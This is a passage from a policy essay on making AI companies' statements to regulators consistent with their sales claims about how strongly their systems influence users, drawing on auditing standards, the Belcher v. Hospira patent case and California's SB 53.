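*Frontier AI Auditing* best addresses the problem of a company selecting its evidence, because at its higher levels auditors assume that the company may be trying to mislead. The DSA's advantage is that it is compulsory, though the company chooses and pays its auditor. Neither would reliably catch the company in the example, because the misleading figure it gave customers was about sales.

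International auditing standards require an auditor who signs off a company's accounts to also read the rest of its annual report and consider whether anything there conflicts with the accounts. Auditors of AI companies could similarly be required to read a company's sales material alongside its risk assessment.

### Making companies show both accounts

Coleman, who compared oil companies' statements to regulators and investors, suggested on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that the EPA ask companies to attach excerpts from their securities disclosures to their comments on proposed rules. This would be cheaper than an audit. Companies might respond by toning down their warnings to the EPA instead of telling investors more, but he argued that the agency would still benefit from less exaggerated comments. He also advised companies to attach the excerpts voluntarily, since regulators would take their concerns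 more seriously and investors would find it harder to sue them.

The proposal would suit claims about influence if companies also attached their sales claims, because an annual report may omit how well a chatbot's ads work. It would cost little and would give both accounts to someone with a reason to compare them. But attaching documents doesn't reveal unreported tests, and a company could bury the important sentence in hundreds of pages. A regulator could reduce the second problem by limiting the excerpts to claims about the same effect and asking the company to explain any difference between them, much as the Supreme Court required Carolyn Cleveland to explain the difference between her claims.

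Under American patent law, conflicting statements to two agencies can have consequences. In *Belcher Pharmaceuticals v. Hospira*, Belcher had sought FDA approval for an injectable form of adrenaline and a patent on its formula. It told the FDA that the formula's pH range, 2.8 to 3.3, was an old one, which helped speed up approval. It later told the patent office that the range was "critical" to its invention. Its chief science officer had taken part in both applications and did not tell the patent office about earlier products he knew of.

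In 2021 a federal appeals court upheld a ruling that the patent was unenforceable. Besides showing the contradiction, Hospira, a competitor, had to prove that the officer had intended to deceive the patent office, and that the office would have refused the patent if it had known about the withheld information. Because the officer had a role in both applications, he could not convincingly claim ignorance. The next year, the patent office told applicants to make sure their statements to it were consistent with what they told other agencies.

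The case doesn't transfer directly to AI, because patent applicants owe the patent office a duty of candour that doesn't apply to a company answering a senator's letter. The remedy is easier to apply. Belcher lost the benefit it had obtained by misleading an agency, and a regulator could similarly withdraw an exemption or low-risk rating that an AI company had obtained with a misleading account of its systems' influence on users.

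### Could these rules backfire?

Companies might respond to stricter rules by saying less. In a comment on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a reader argues that the ban on misleading statements gives AI companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. This is a real danger for interviews and blog posts, which are voluntary, but SB 53 limits it by requiring large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, so complete silence would break the law. Advertising has a weaker safeguard, because only customers' demand for numbers discourages a company from using puffery instead.

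A company might also stop running tests, which is harder to prevent. If proof of a 20% lift would bring in $10 million in extra ad sales but raise the expected cost of regulation by $15 million, the company would do better not to run the test. A regulator could remove that advantage by assuming that a large company's system, if not adequately tested, is as influential as the strongest comparable system with published results. A company that believed its system had a smaller effect would then have a reason to test it. The assumption would have to exclude small companies, which may not have enough users for a reliable experiment.

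Consistency rules could also discourage companies from sharing information in confidence. Anthropic gave METR a franker risk report than the one it published, and might not have done so if both versions had to be identical. A better rule would let a company include more detail in the confidential version but require the public one to give the same conclusion and degree of uncertainty. SB 53 already has provisions that would help enforce such a rule. Developers who redact a document the law requires them to publish must describe and justify the redactions as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. A regulator who later suspected that the public version was misleading would then have something to compare it with.
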